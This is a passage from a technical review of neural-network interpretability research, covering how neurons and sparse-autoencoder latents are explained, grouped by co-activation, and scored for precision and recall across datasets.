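The head's input can contain 24,576 latents of another autoencoder, which gives about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues used the weights to select 10,000 candidate pairs for each attention latent. They then ranked these pairs either by their weights or by gradients, which measure how much each pair affects the latent on a small set of texts. They predict that the latent fires if at least one of the chosen skip-gram rules applies. Each rule is an AND, and the rules are joined with OR, so the description has the same form as a neuron graph without fixed distances.

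Adding a rule can only add predicted firings, so recall can't fall, but precision can. In the experiment, the approximation improved with more rules, and about 100 were enough to describe most latents well. Ranking by gradients gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Latents in later layers had lower scores and needed more rules. Foote and colleagues' graphs also became less accurate in later layers.

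The test used equal numbers of passages that strongly activate the latent and random passages that don't activate it at all. As Friedman and colleagues acknowledge, this favours recall over precision, because random passages rarely resemble the activating ones. As with neuron graphs, precision could be much lower on ordinary text, where the latent fires less often.

#### Why absence rules matter

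To look for absence rules, the researchers took each latent's strongest skip-gram rule and checked whether another input latent would attract more attention while working against the output. They found such a distractor for most latents across the model, and for more than a quarter of those in the first layer. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the latent's activation was lower on average in those passages. To test whether distractors caused the drop, the researchers added distracting tokens to the start of passages in the first-layer experiments, and the activation fell further with each added copy.

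Any explanation that lists only what excites a unit will miss rules like these. A text that contains the distractor activates the unit weakly or not at all, so it is unlikely to be among the top examples that people or language models read. The resulting explanation predicts that the unit will fire on texts where it doesn't, and adding more top examples doesn't help. Neuron graphs and semantic regexes couldn't express the exception even if someone noticed it, because they have no NOT operator.

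The same problem applies to neurons. In $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $x_2$ has a negative weight and can cancel $x_1$, but the top examples would show only $x_1$. Friedman and colleagues don't establish how often this happens in trained neurons, because they leave the way feed-forward blocks process attention features to future work.

### Crosscoder features at a neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines how much several features contribute to one neuron at the same time. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but its latents reconstruct a model's activations in many layers at once. The researchers trained one with 1,536 latents on a small language model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M.

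On a given token, each active latent adds some amount $c_j$ to a neuron's weighted sum. The amount is the latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its direction with the neuron's input weights. The latent with the largest absolute contribution is the dominant one. For any other latent $j$, the measure of its interaction with the dominant latent is proportional to

$$\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \rVert\, |c_j|$$

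where $\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's output weights. The measure is therefore high if a second latent contributes a lot to a neuron that has a large effect on the rest of the model.

The crosscoder measure differs from the interaction $I$ defined earlier. If two latents contribute 3 and 1 to a ReLU neuron with no bias, the response to both is 4, the sum of the separate responses, so $I$ is 0. The crosscoder measure still indicates an interaction, because $|c_j|$ is 1. At a ReLU neuron, $|I|$ can't exceed the size of the smaller contribution, so a low value of the crosscoder measure can rule out a strong interaction, but a high value doesn't establish one.

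The approach comes from an attempt to prove how well a model performs by treating each latent separately. The measure is an upper limit on the error from ignoring all but the dominant latent. It takes little compute, whereas the Shapley–Taylor index, a standard measure that averages pairwise effects over many combinations of features, takes exponentially more as features are added. Removing latents according to either measure had similar effects on the model.

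In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant latent supplied on average only about 30% of the total absolute contribution to a neuron. Penalizing the contributions of the other latents during training doubled this share to 60%, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. When only the dominant latent was kept at each neuron in the second layer on each token, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63% of the performance it had with all its latents, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

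The two cases describe the same neurons with different features, so whether a neuron seems to combine many features or respond mainly to one depends partly on the choice of features. With a stronger penalty, the full crosscoder preserved only half as much of the model's performance in that layer. Among penalised crosscoders, one that describes each neuron more simply can therefore represent the model less accurately.

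### Possible inputs and real text

The main advantage of reading a neuron's weights is that it doesn't require a sample of activating text, and the weights are the same whichever dataset is used to study it. A sample can miss a rare meaning, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same unit can appear to have different meanings in different datasets.

A model's weights can also reveal how it responds to unusual inputs. Pearce and colleagues used the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier to design patterns that made it misread images. In one model, the patterns used only pixels near the edge of the image, which contain ink in fewer than 1% of images. Someone who studied the model's responses to typical digits would probably not have looked there.

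The same example shows the main weakness. Weights contain no direct information about which inputs occur, so a response to pixels that are almost always blank looks as important as one the model uses constantly. Suppose that in a language model, one pair of features has an interaction of 5 but occurs together on one token in a million, while another pair has an interaction of 0.1 and occurs together on one token in a hundred. The second pair contributes 200 times as much to the neuron's average activation, even though its interaction is 50 times smaller.

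Superposition makes this worse, because feature directions overlap and most pairs of features will interact to some degree in the weights. Many of these interactions may be harmless side effects because the features rarely occur together. Counting them as meanings would make almost every neuron look highly polysemantic.

Text can help identify which interactions matter. Friedman and colleagues used it this way for absence rules. They found candidate distractors in the weights, then checked how often each one appeared in passages that matched the rule. A distractor that appears in a quarter of those passages belongs in the explanation, but adding one that appears in only one in a hundred thousand would make the explanation longer and almost never change its predictions.

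## Graphs of neurons that are active together

Recorded activations on real text show how often two features occur together, which a neuron's weights don't. Researchers can use these records to build a co-activation graph, in which each node is a neuron or latent and each edge joins two units that fire together more often than they would by chance. Such a graph might help separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. If a neuron fires with one set of units on "stop" and with another set on city names, the two sets distinguish meanings that the neuron's own activation doesn't.

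### Building the graph

To build a co-activation graph, researchers run the model on a large body of text and record where each unit fires. They count the times each pair of units fires together and compare this count with the number expected if the two fired independently. They keep the strongest edges and use a clustering algorithm to look for groups of units with many edges between them and few to other units.

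The comparison with chance matters because units that fire often will also coincide often. Suppose two neurons each fire on 1% of tokens. If they were independent, they would fire together on 0.01% of tokens, or 100 times in a million. If they actually fire together on 0.2% of tokens, or 2,000 times in a million, the rate is 20 times what chance predicts:

$$\frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)} = \frac{0.002}{0.01 \times 0.01} = 20$$

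Two other neurons might each fire on 40% of tokens and fire together on 20%. This second pair fires together far more often than the first, but at only 1.25 times the rate expected by chance. Some common measures would still rank it higher.

| Measure | Rare pair | Frequent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to chance | 20 | 1.25 |
| Share of one neuron's firings that coincide with the other's | 0.20 | 0.50 |
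| IoU of the two sets of firings | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Normalised pointwise mutual information | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| z-score, in a million tokens | 192 | 167 |

The second and third measures don't correct for chance. Normalised pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio to chance, divided by $-\log p(A,B)$. It is 0 if the neurons fire together at the chance rate and 1 if they only ever fire together. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the joint count exceeds the expected count. It measures how certain an association is rather than how strong, because it grows with the amount of text. On 100 million tokens, both z-scores would be ten times as high.

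*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared two of these measures on latents that occur in the same documents. It mainly used normalised pointwise mutual information, because fewer pairs scored high on it than on the uncorrected share, which made a cut-off easier to choose. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) correlates the activations of feed-forward neurons, so it needs no firing threshold.

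The rules for keeping edges and choosing clusters also affect the result. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) kept the 1% of latent pairs with the highest normalised mutual information, then used the Leiden clustering algorithm to find 814 groups of at least four latents. A rule that always keeps 1% of pairs will produce a graph even if none of the associations is strong. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also clusters latents, and chooses the number of clusters partly by how well a description fits each one. This favours clusters that people can name, so finding such clusters is weaker evidence that the model organises its latents this way.

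### Edges that come from a shared topic

Even an edge between neurons that fire together at 20 times the chance rate may have a trivial cause. Suppose that 5% of tokens are in French, and that both neurons fire only on French text. One fires on nouns, which make up 20% of the French tokens. The other fires throughout recipes, which also make up 20%. Each neuron then fires on 0.20 × 5%, or 1%, of all tokens. If nouns are as common in recipes as in other French text, the neurons fire together on 0.20 × 0.20 × 5%, or 0.2%, of all tokens, which is 20 times the 0.01% expected by chance.

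With the same numbers, the two neurons are active together within French text exactly as often as chance predicts. The edge shows only that both respond to French, not that they contribute to the same task or that one affects the other. Computing the expected count separately for each language would remove the edge. However, two neurons can also be active together because both respond to the same subject, file format or source of text, and nobody can correct for every such cause.

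Whether two latents count as active together also depends on the length of text researchers examine. Two latents that never fire on the same token can still fire in the same documents because they share a topic. By contrast, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found pairs that shared documents mostly because they fired on the same token or on consecutive ones.

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built separate graphs for the sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of a biology textbook. The nodes were latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. They first removed latents for punctuation, formatting and general textbook style, partly by checking which latents were also active in a history and a geology textbook. This prevents many uninteresting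 edges, but two biology latents can still be connected just because they belong to the same chapter.

### Functional networks and separate modules

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, skipped the pairwise counts and used independent component analysis, a method from brain imaging. It treats the recorded activations $X$ as mixtures of hidden signals $S$ that are as independent of one another as possible:

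$$X = AS$$

The matrix $A$ records how strongly each unit follows each hidden signal. The units that follow a signal most strongly form a functional network. The units in this study were the output values of the feed-forward blocks, 9,216 in GPT-2. Each value combines contributions from all the neurons in its layer, so a functional network here is not a group of neurons in the usual sense.

The researchers extracted ten networks from 100 texts, then analysed 100 other texts one at a time to look for similar networks. They counted an IoU above 0.2 as a match because such networks look similar by eye. Two networks of equal size must share more than a third of their units to meet this threshold. In GPT-2, one network had 208 matches in Wikipedia articles alone. In ChatGLM3-6B, a larger model, all ten networks together had only 19 matches across news, Wikipedia, mathematics and code. Liu, Gao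 and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks from a short text can't capture them. The networks may also be less stable in larger models.

The researchers tested whether the networks matter by masking the networks' units and measuring GPT-2's accuracy on tasks they had fine-tuned it for. The ten networks together contained less than 2% of the units.

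| Task | No masking | Random 15% of units masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |

The networks contain important units, but the comparison doesn't show that the grouping matters. On news topics, masking one network of 36 units reduced accuracy to 0.575, while masking another of 72 units left it at 0.847. A few essential units could therefore cause most of the accuracy loss. If there were five such units, masking a random 15% of units would miss all five 44% of the time. A better baseline would mask the same number of units, chosen only for their large outputs.

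Masking ten networks in Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B reduced most scores to almost zero. This is worse than guessing on tasks with two possible answers, because the models no longer produced coherent, relevant text. Such a general failure is weak evidence of what any one network does.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They sorted neurons and texts at the same time, so that each module $k$ consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of texts $S_k$ on which those neurons are unusually active. Activity within the modules is

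$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k|\,|S_k|}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s average absolute activation on text $j$, in standard deviations from that neuron's mean. The method multiplies $\xi$ by a score that penalises very small modules. It then moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever module gives the highest result, until no move helps.

With ten modules in the largest model, $\xi$ was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for k-means. But the method searches for a high $\xi$ directly, so the higher score mainly shows that the search works. For a more independent test, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the category of new texts from the average activity of each module. Its accuracy was 75% with their ten modules and 73% with those of the best baseline. With 15 modules, the accuracies were 82% and 79%. They didn't compare these results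 with random groups of neurons, so it is unclear how much the accuracy depends on having good modules.

This design can't separate a neuron's meanings because each neuron belongs to exactly one module. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification that assigns each neuron its primary function. The design also uses absolute activations, which hide the difference between strongly positive and strongly negative values. Neuron 9005 in Gemma 2 2B, which has a different function for each sign, would count as equally active in both roles.

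### Groups of neurons that matter to the same predictions

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, counted how often two neurons mattered to the same prediction, rather than how often they fired together. For each of about ten million prompts, they estimated how much every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B influenced the most likely next token, and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer. They estimated influence by multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the token's log-probability changes with that activation. An edge therefore means that two neurons influence the output on the same prompts, not that one influences the other.

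An edge required a z-score of at least 8, which is not strict for so much text. With 14,336 neurons per layer, an average neuron would be among the top five about once in 2,900 prompts. Two average neurons would both be among the top five by chance about 1.2 times in ten million prompts, and around ten such prompts would be enough for a z-score of 8. The edges are therefore more useful for finding candidate groups than as evidence that a group does something.

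Shilov and colleagues tested the candidates on new prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", removing the six neurons changed the predictions substantially, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is 0 if they are identical). Removing all the other neurons in those layers, except four that are influential on a large share of all prompts, changed the predictions very little, with a median of 0.053. The group was also specific to this behaviour, since 99.7% of the prompts on which the full group passed the tests ended in "an".

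Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, because the others still promoted the right words. Someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that none mattered. Groups like this were the exception, though. For about 90% of new prompts, no group of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of even one layer.

The Leiden algorithm puts each neuron in only one group per run. Shilov and colleagues ran it at six levels of detail and pooled the results, so a neuron can appear in several groups. Because these groups may just be larger and smaller versions of the same one, appearing in several is not evidence that a neuron has several meanings.

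### Groups that can share a neuron

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used a method that allows overlapping groups, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. It approximates a table of activations $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a group, with a positive or negative weight for every neuron. Each column of $Y$ records how much of each group is present on a token. These amounts can't be negative, so the method has to build each token's activations by adding groups together. It also keeps only the largest weights in each group and sets the rest to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, it keeps 1% of the weights, which leaves about 143 neurons per group.

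In an invented example, three neurons have these activations:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Two groups, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), reproduce the table exactly. "Monday" contains the first group once, "Tuesday" contains it twice, and "Paris" contains the second group once. Neuron 2 has the same activation on "Monday" and "Paris", but it belongs to a different group each time, so the other neuron active with it distinguishes its two meanings.

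But the method won't always find the features a model uses. In the earlier toy case of superposition, two neurons represented three features as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two are enough to reproduce every activation, so the factorisation could leave out the third.

#### Tests by intervention

In their main comparison, Shafran and colleagues extracted 100 groups per layer from activations on only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 concepts. GPT-4o-mini also described each group. The researchers then amplified one group at a time while Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B continued the prompt "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 2 how well the continuations expressed the group's description, and separately how fluent they were. The score combined the two ratings.

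The groups scored higher than sparse autoencoder latents in every layer. They often matched or exceeded a supervised method that takes the difference between average activations on sentences with and without a concept. But the groups' scores were low, averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2 in five layers of Llama, even though the researchers kept each group's best result across several strengths and both directions.

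A more specific test used the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. The groups for the seven days shared some neurons, and each group also had neurons of its own. The researchers amplified the shared neurons and each day's own neurons separately, and measured how this changed the logits of the day names, which are the scores the model turns into probabilities.

| Neurons amplified | Change for the same day | Change for the other days |
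|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. These neurons thus seem to represent days in general, while the other neurons select a particular day. The evidence for selection is stronger because it depends on differences between the days. Raising every word's score equally doesn't change a model's probabilities, so the shared neurons' effect on days should be compared with their effect on other words, such as months, but the published results cover only days.

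Shafran and colleagues also tested whether such hierarchies are common. They factorised the groups themselves to get broader "parent" groups, then checked whether amplifying a parent promoted the same words as amplifying its "children". In Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 words a parent promoted most included, on average, 46% of its children's top words, compared with 5% for randomly chosen groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 37% and 0%. The children of one parent promoted almost entirely different words from one another.

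This shows that the hierarchy predicts something about the model's output. But the factorisation links a parent to groups with similar neurons, so some similarity in their effects is unsurprising. A stricter baseline would combine several unrelated groups into an artificial parent and measure how many of those groups' top words it promotes. If artificial parents did nearly as well as the real ones, the result would reflect shared neurons more than a natural hierarchy of concepts.

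### Feature families among latents

Latents are a useful comparison because each usually has a clearer meaning than a neuron. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and computer science papers, then studied the latents. Each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole abstract.

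For latents $i$ and $j$, they divided the number of abstracts on which both fired by the number on which $i$ fired, and kept the pairs whose ratio was above 0.1 as edges in a graph. They then kept only the strongest edges that connect the latents without forming a loop, and pointed each edge from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. A feature family consists of a frequent parent, such as a broad research topic, and the rarer latents below it.

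Dividing by only one latent's frequency doesn't fully correct for chance. In the smallest autoencoder, an average latent fires on about 0.5% of abstracts, so the cut-off of 0.1 is 19 times the chance rate. But a parent that fires on 15% of abstracts would exceed the cut-off even with unrelated latents. The method could therefore make very frequent latents look like parents of unrelated concepts.

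In the astronomy abstracts, a parent typically fired with its children 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with one another. For computer science, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so the hierarchy was much less clear. Given one description of a whole family, GPT-4o predicted which abstracts would activate that family, with a typical F1 between 0.73 and 0.86. However, O'Neill and colleagues built the families only from latents whose individual descriptions already worked well.

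The latents in a family form a hierarchy of meanings, where one latent's topic may be a narrower part of its parent's. Neurons for the days of the week have a similar structure. A polysemantic neuron needs a different description, because its meanings may have no common parent. If it has two meanings, the neurons that fire with it for one should rarely fire with those that fire with it for the other, so removing it from the graph should leave two separate groups.

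### What the partners reveal about one neuron

Shafran and colleagues come closest to showing that different partners separate a neuron's meanings. Their groups can share neurons, and they showed that the neurons specific to one day of the week steer the model towards that day. But the days are closely related, so the neurons shared by all seven are faceted at most. They also amplified the shared and day-specific neurons separately, so they didn't test whether a shared neuron's effect depends on its partners.

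None of these studies shows that a neuron with two unrelated meanings has a different set of partners for each. One could test this by recording which other neurons fire each time the neuron does, then clustering these records. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a similar approach, which clusters the model's internal vectors on texts that activate a neuron. If the clusters matched the neuron's meanings on new text, its partners would distinguish those meanings. Amplifying the neuron along with each set of partners could then show whether its effect on the output also differs between the sets.

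Even then, predicting a neuron from its partners wouldn't explain what it responds to. In the French example, knowing that one neuron fires raises the probability that the other does from 1% to 20%, even for someone who doesn't know that either responds to French. A perfect duplicate of a neuron would predict it without error but still wouldn't show what it responds to. Such predictions also require running the model to get the partners' activations, whereas someone with a description of the text that activates the neuron can predict when it will fire without running the model.

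Connecting a group to the text requires describing the inputs on which it is active. Winnicki and colleagues label edges by comparing sentences that activate both latents with other sentences. Shafran and colleagues tested their descriptions on new sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. More than 75% of the groups matched activations better on sentences that fit the description than on unrelated ones. Meaningless groups should do so about half the time. The test measures the group's combined pattern, so a description can pass even if one of the neurons also fires on something unrelated.

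## Tests on unseen text and by intervention

An explanation that does well on sentences written to fit it may do badly on ordinary text, where many neurons fire rarely. Suppose an explanation predicts 80% of a neuron's firings and wrongly predicts a firing on one in 5,000 of the other tokens. If the neuron fires on one token in 100, a million tokens contain 10,000 firings. The explanation predicts 8,000 of them and adds 198 false alarms, so its precision is about 0.98. If the neuron fires on one token in 10,000, there are 100 firings. The explanation predicts 80 of them and adds 200 false alarms, so its precision is about 0.29.

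In general, if the neuron fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and the explanation has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

On a test set where the neuron fires on half the tokens, the same explanation would have a precision of 0.9998. Researchers use such test sets because rare neurons seldom fire in random text. The rarer neuron fires only about ten times in 100,000 random tokens. Researchers could still estimate precision on ordinary text by measuring recall on known firings and the false alarm rate on random text, then combining the two with the formula. But at one false alarm in 5,000 tokens, they would need about 50,000 random tokens to see ten false alarms.

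### Scores that miss one kind of error

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scores themselves. They took the correct concept for a unit and either removed half of its labels at random, which made it too narrow, or added as many wrong labels as it had right ones, which made it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases.

The table covers a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 and an explanation of it that was perfect before the change. Without the change, the explanation would score 1 in every row.

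| Score | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.99995 |

Both changes correspond to common mistakes. A label is too narrow if it names only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, and too broad if it leaves out necessary context. Balanced accuracy falls when a label misses a meaning but barely changes when it leaves out context.

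Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the tests on real units from image and language models and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001. F1, IoU and correlation fell in at least 93% of cases, whether the concept was too narrow or too broad. Balanced accuracy fell in 99% of cases when the concept was too narrow, but only 54% when it was too broad. The AUC that *CoSy* and INVERT use has the opposite weakness, falling in 53% of cases when the concept was too narrow and nearly all when it was too broad.

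Even a good scoring metric can fail on a badly chosen test set. Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample. When half of the inputs were those that activated the unit most strongly, as in OpenAI's scoring of GPT-2 XL neurons, the correlation fell in only 60% of the cases where the concept was too broad. That sample contains so few near misses that correlation behaves almost like recall.

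Many studies still rely on scores with these weaknesses. Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that compare simulated with real activations and only one that uses F1. SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, asks a language model which held-out sequences activate a latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the score as the share of correct answers, which is plain accuracy, a metric that failed both tests. If the benchmark used equal numbers of active and inactive sequences, the score would equal balanced accuracy, which is still insensitive to false alarms.

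### Token patterns as a cheap test of precision

The study that Feldhus and Kopf list under F1 is *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI. They describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label for every "stop" scored highly under OpenAI's earlier method, because it covered all the firings and the test gave too little weight to false alarms. If one "stop" in ten followed "don't" or "can't", the label's precision would be only 0.10. Gao and colleagues warn that such failures become more severe as autoencoders grow, because their latents become rarer and more specific.

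They considered it too expensive to measure the precision of a prose label by running GPT-4 on a great deal of text, so they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph. Its explanations are sets of n-grams (short runs of tokens) with wildcards, which a program can check with little compute.

As in the original method, they shorten each activating passage and use padding to find which of the remaining tokens can become wildcards. They also add padding at the beginning to check whether the latent depends on the token's absolute position. They build the patterns from up to 16 activations and measure recall on another 16.

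Both sets are random samples of the latent's nonzero activations, whereas the original Neuron to Graph study built and tested its graphs on the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Gao and colleagues' recall therefore also covers weaker activations. Their estimate for any one latent is imprecise, since a recall of 0.56 on 16 activations has a standard error of about 0.12.

Their precision is harder to interpret because, by the formula above, it could change greatly depending on which passages they chose. Their two published examples show passages with the predicted and real firings marked, but their description of the method doesn't include how they chose these passages.

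In one example, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so nearly every firing they predicted was right, but they missed almost half of the actual firings. In the other, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.05. Gao and colleagues chose the pair to illustrate high and low scores, so it doesn't show how a typical latent scores.

They also used the scores to compare autoencoders on GPT-2 small. Their preferred type, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. With a similar number of active latents, patterns for TopK autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the recall of patterns for standard autoencoders, and over 0.9 times the precision. Patterns generally worked better when an autoencoder had many latents and few were active at once.

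One autoencoder with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active on each token, also scored well, but for a trivial reason. Its latents fire on 25% of tokens on average, and for a latent that fires that often, a rule that always predicts firing has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25 without describing any pattern.

#### Running the model on its explanations

Gao and colleagues then used the patterns to predict every latent's activation, passed the predictions through the decoder, and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result instead of the real layer 8 vectors. If the explanations are good, the model should still predict the next token well. Mu and Andreas had proposed a test of this kind for their formulas.

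Before decoding, Gao and colleagues multiply each latent's predicted activation $s$ by a constant that brings it as close as possible to the true activation $a$ on average:

$$\frac{E[s\,a]}{E[s^2]}$$

Here $E$ is the average over tokens. Suppose the patterns predict an activation of 1 on ten tokens, but the latent has an activation of 1 on only two of them and 0 on the other eight. The constant is then 0.2, so an explanation with many false alarms has little influence on the model. Missed firings also count against the explanation, because the model loses whatever the latent would have contributed.

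The patterns preserved more of GPT-2's performance than explanations limited to pairs of adjacent tokens, and results improved with larger autoencoders and fewer active latents. Because the test replaces all latents at once, it can't show which individual explanations are good. But unlike F1, it weights both kinds of error by their effect on the model.

#### Later tests of precision

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the same concern about descriptions written by a language model. It used regular expressions, which a program can match exactly, as the correct answers. About half of the descriptions had an F1 above 0.995, and the rest tended to be too broad, to varying degrees.

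The paper also explains why held-out text may not reveal the problem. Suppose a latent fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the dataset contains "Tom" only in that phrase. The language model would probably label the latent "Tom", and that label would get a perfect score on held-out text from the same dataset.

Better negative examples can catch some of these mistakes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which the explanations and the evaluation use separate sets of articles, each with about 500,000 tokens. For each latent, the evaluation includes up to 50 activating passages from across the range of activations and 50 random inactive ones. It also includes up to 50 passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder vector fires. For a latent that responds to "don't stop", these might include "stop" in other contexts,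 which random passages would rarely contain.

Two language models write the descriptions in this test, and each judges the other's. This makes a description less likely to succeed because of its writer's idiosyncratic reading of an ambiguous word. But the difficult passages were specially selected, so we can't use them to estimate how often false alarms would occur in ordinary text.

Keeping the test examples separate from the explainer's examples also takes care. Chen found that delphi, EleutherAI's software for testing descriptions, resets its random seed between drawing the explainer's examples and the test examples. As a result, ten of the 50 test examples for every latent had already been shown to the explainer.

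Researchers can also test a description by generating inputs from it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that one latent on Neuronpedia had a label about instructions for web development, but texts generated from the label didn't activate the latent at all. Another latent was supposed to respond to third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These are two selected cases, but they show how generated text can expose a wrong label that sounds plausible. Oikarinen and colleagues point out, however, that such tests favour labels that are too narrow, because text generated from a label is unlikely to include examples of a meaning the label omits.

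### Meanings that change with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* describes a related problem, in which a unit seems to have one clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. For example, one unit seemed to respond to song titles in Quora questions. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. In novels, it responded most strongly to descriptions of someone taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase.

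To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the most activating ones or chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets where both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest activations of a unit | 20 of 25 |
| Furthest along a random direction | 27 of 33 |
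| Random selection | 4 of 29 |

On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions, which mix all the units arbitrarily, produced patterns just as often as single units did. A clear pattern among a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentence vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each of the four datasets occupies its own region of the vector space. The sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset are therefore likely to be close together and share a pattern, while those furthest along it in another dataset lie in a different region and share a different pattern.

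Some trends were real within one dataset but didn't carry over to another. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a unit's activation for 27% of the word-unit pairs the researchers examined. The trend had the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only about 6% of the pairs.

These units are entries of the final-layer vector for BERT's CLS token, not neurons in a feed-forward block. No nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so Ferrando and colleagues' argument for studying individual neurons doesn't apply to them. Random directions might do worse if compared with feed-forward neurons. But choosing similar texts from a narrow dataset is a risk for any unit.

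*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial defence for feed-forward neurons that promote one particular next token, since their effect on the output may be consistent even if the contexts that activate them vary. In the study, each neuron's top prompts also came from at least two of the many sources in the Pile, a large collection of texts. This makes a shared pattern more convincing, though the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly in only one kind of text.

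The choice of dataset also affects which units seem well explained. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that average scores for autoencoder latents were mostly stable, but the ranking of individual latents was not. The highest-scoring latents on one corpus sometimes overlapped with those on another little more than expected by chance. Some differences between corpora may be genuine, since a latent for prose has little to respond to in computer code. But the rankings also changed with a new draw of examples, even though the latents stayed the same. Researchers who select the best-explained latents for further study should therefore score them again on new examples first.

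### Scores for random networks and shuffled labels

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless unit or explanation would get. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with randomized weights. In many settings, explanations of the resulting latents scored about as well as explanations of latents from trained models.

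The explanations may still be accurate, because even a random transformer gives different words different vectors, so a latent could fire reliably on one word. But the score doesn't measure whether the model learned to represent that word in a useful way. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routine comparisons with random networks, along with measures of how abstract a latent is.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Their baselines fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns at random values. Explanations for these baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In a test of causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

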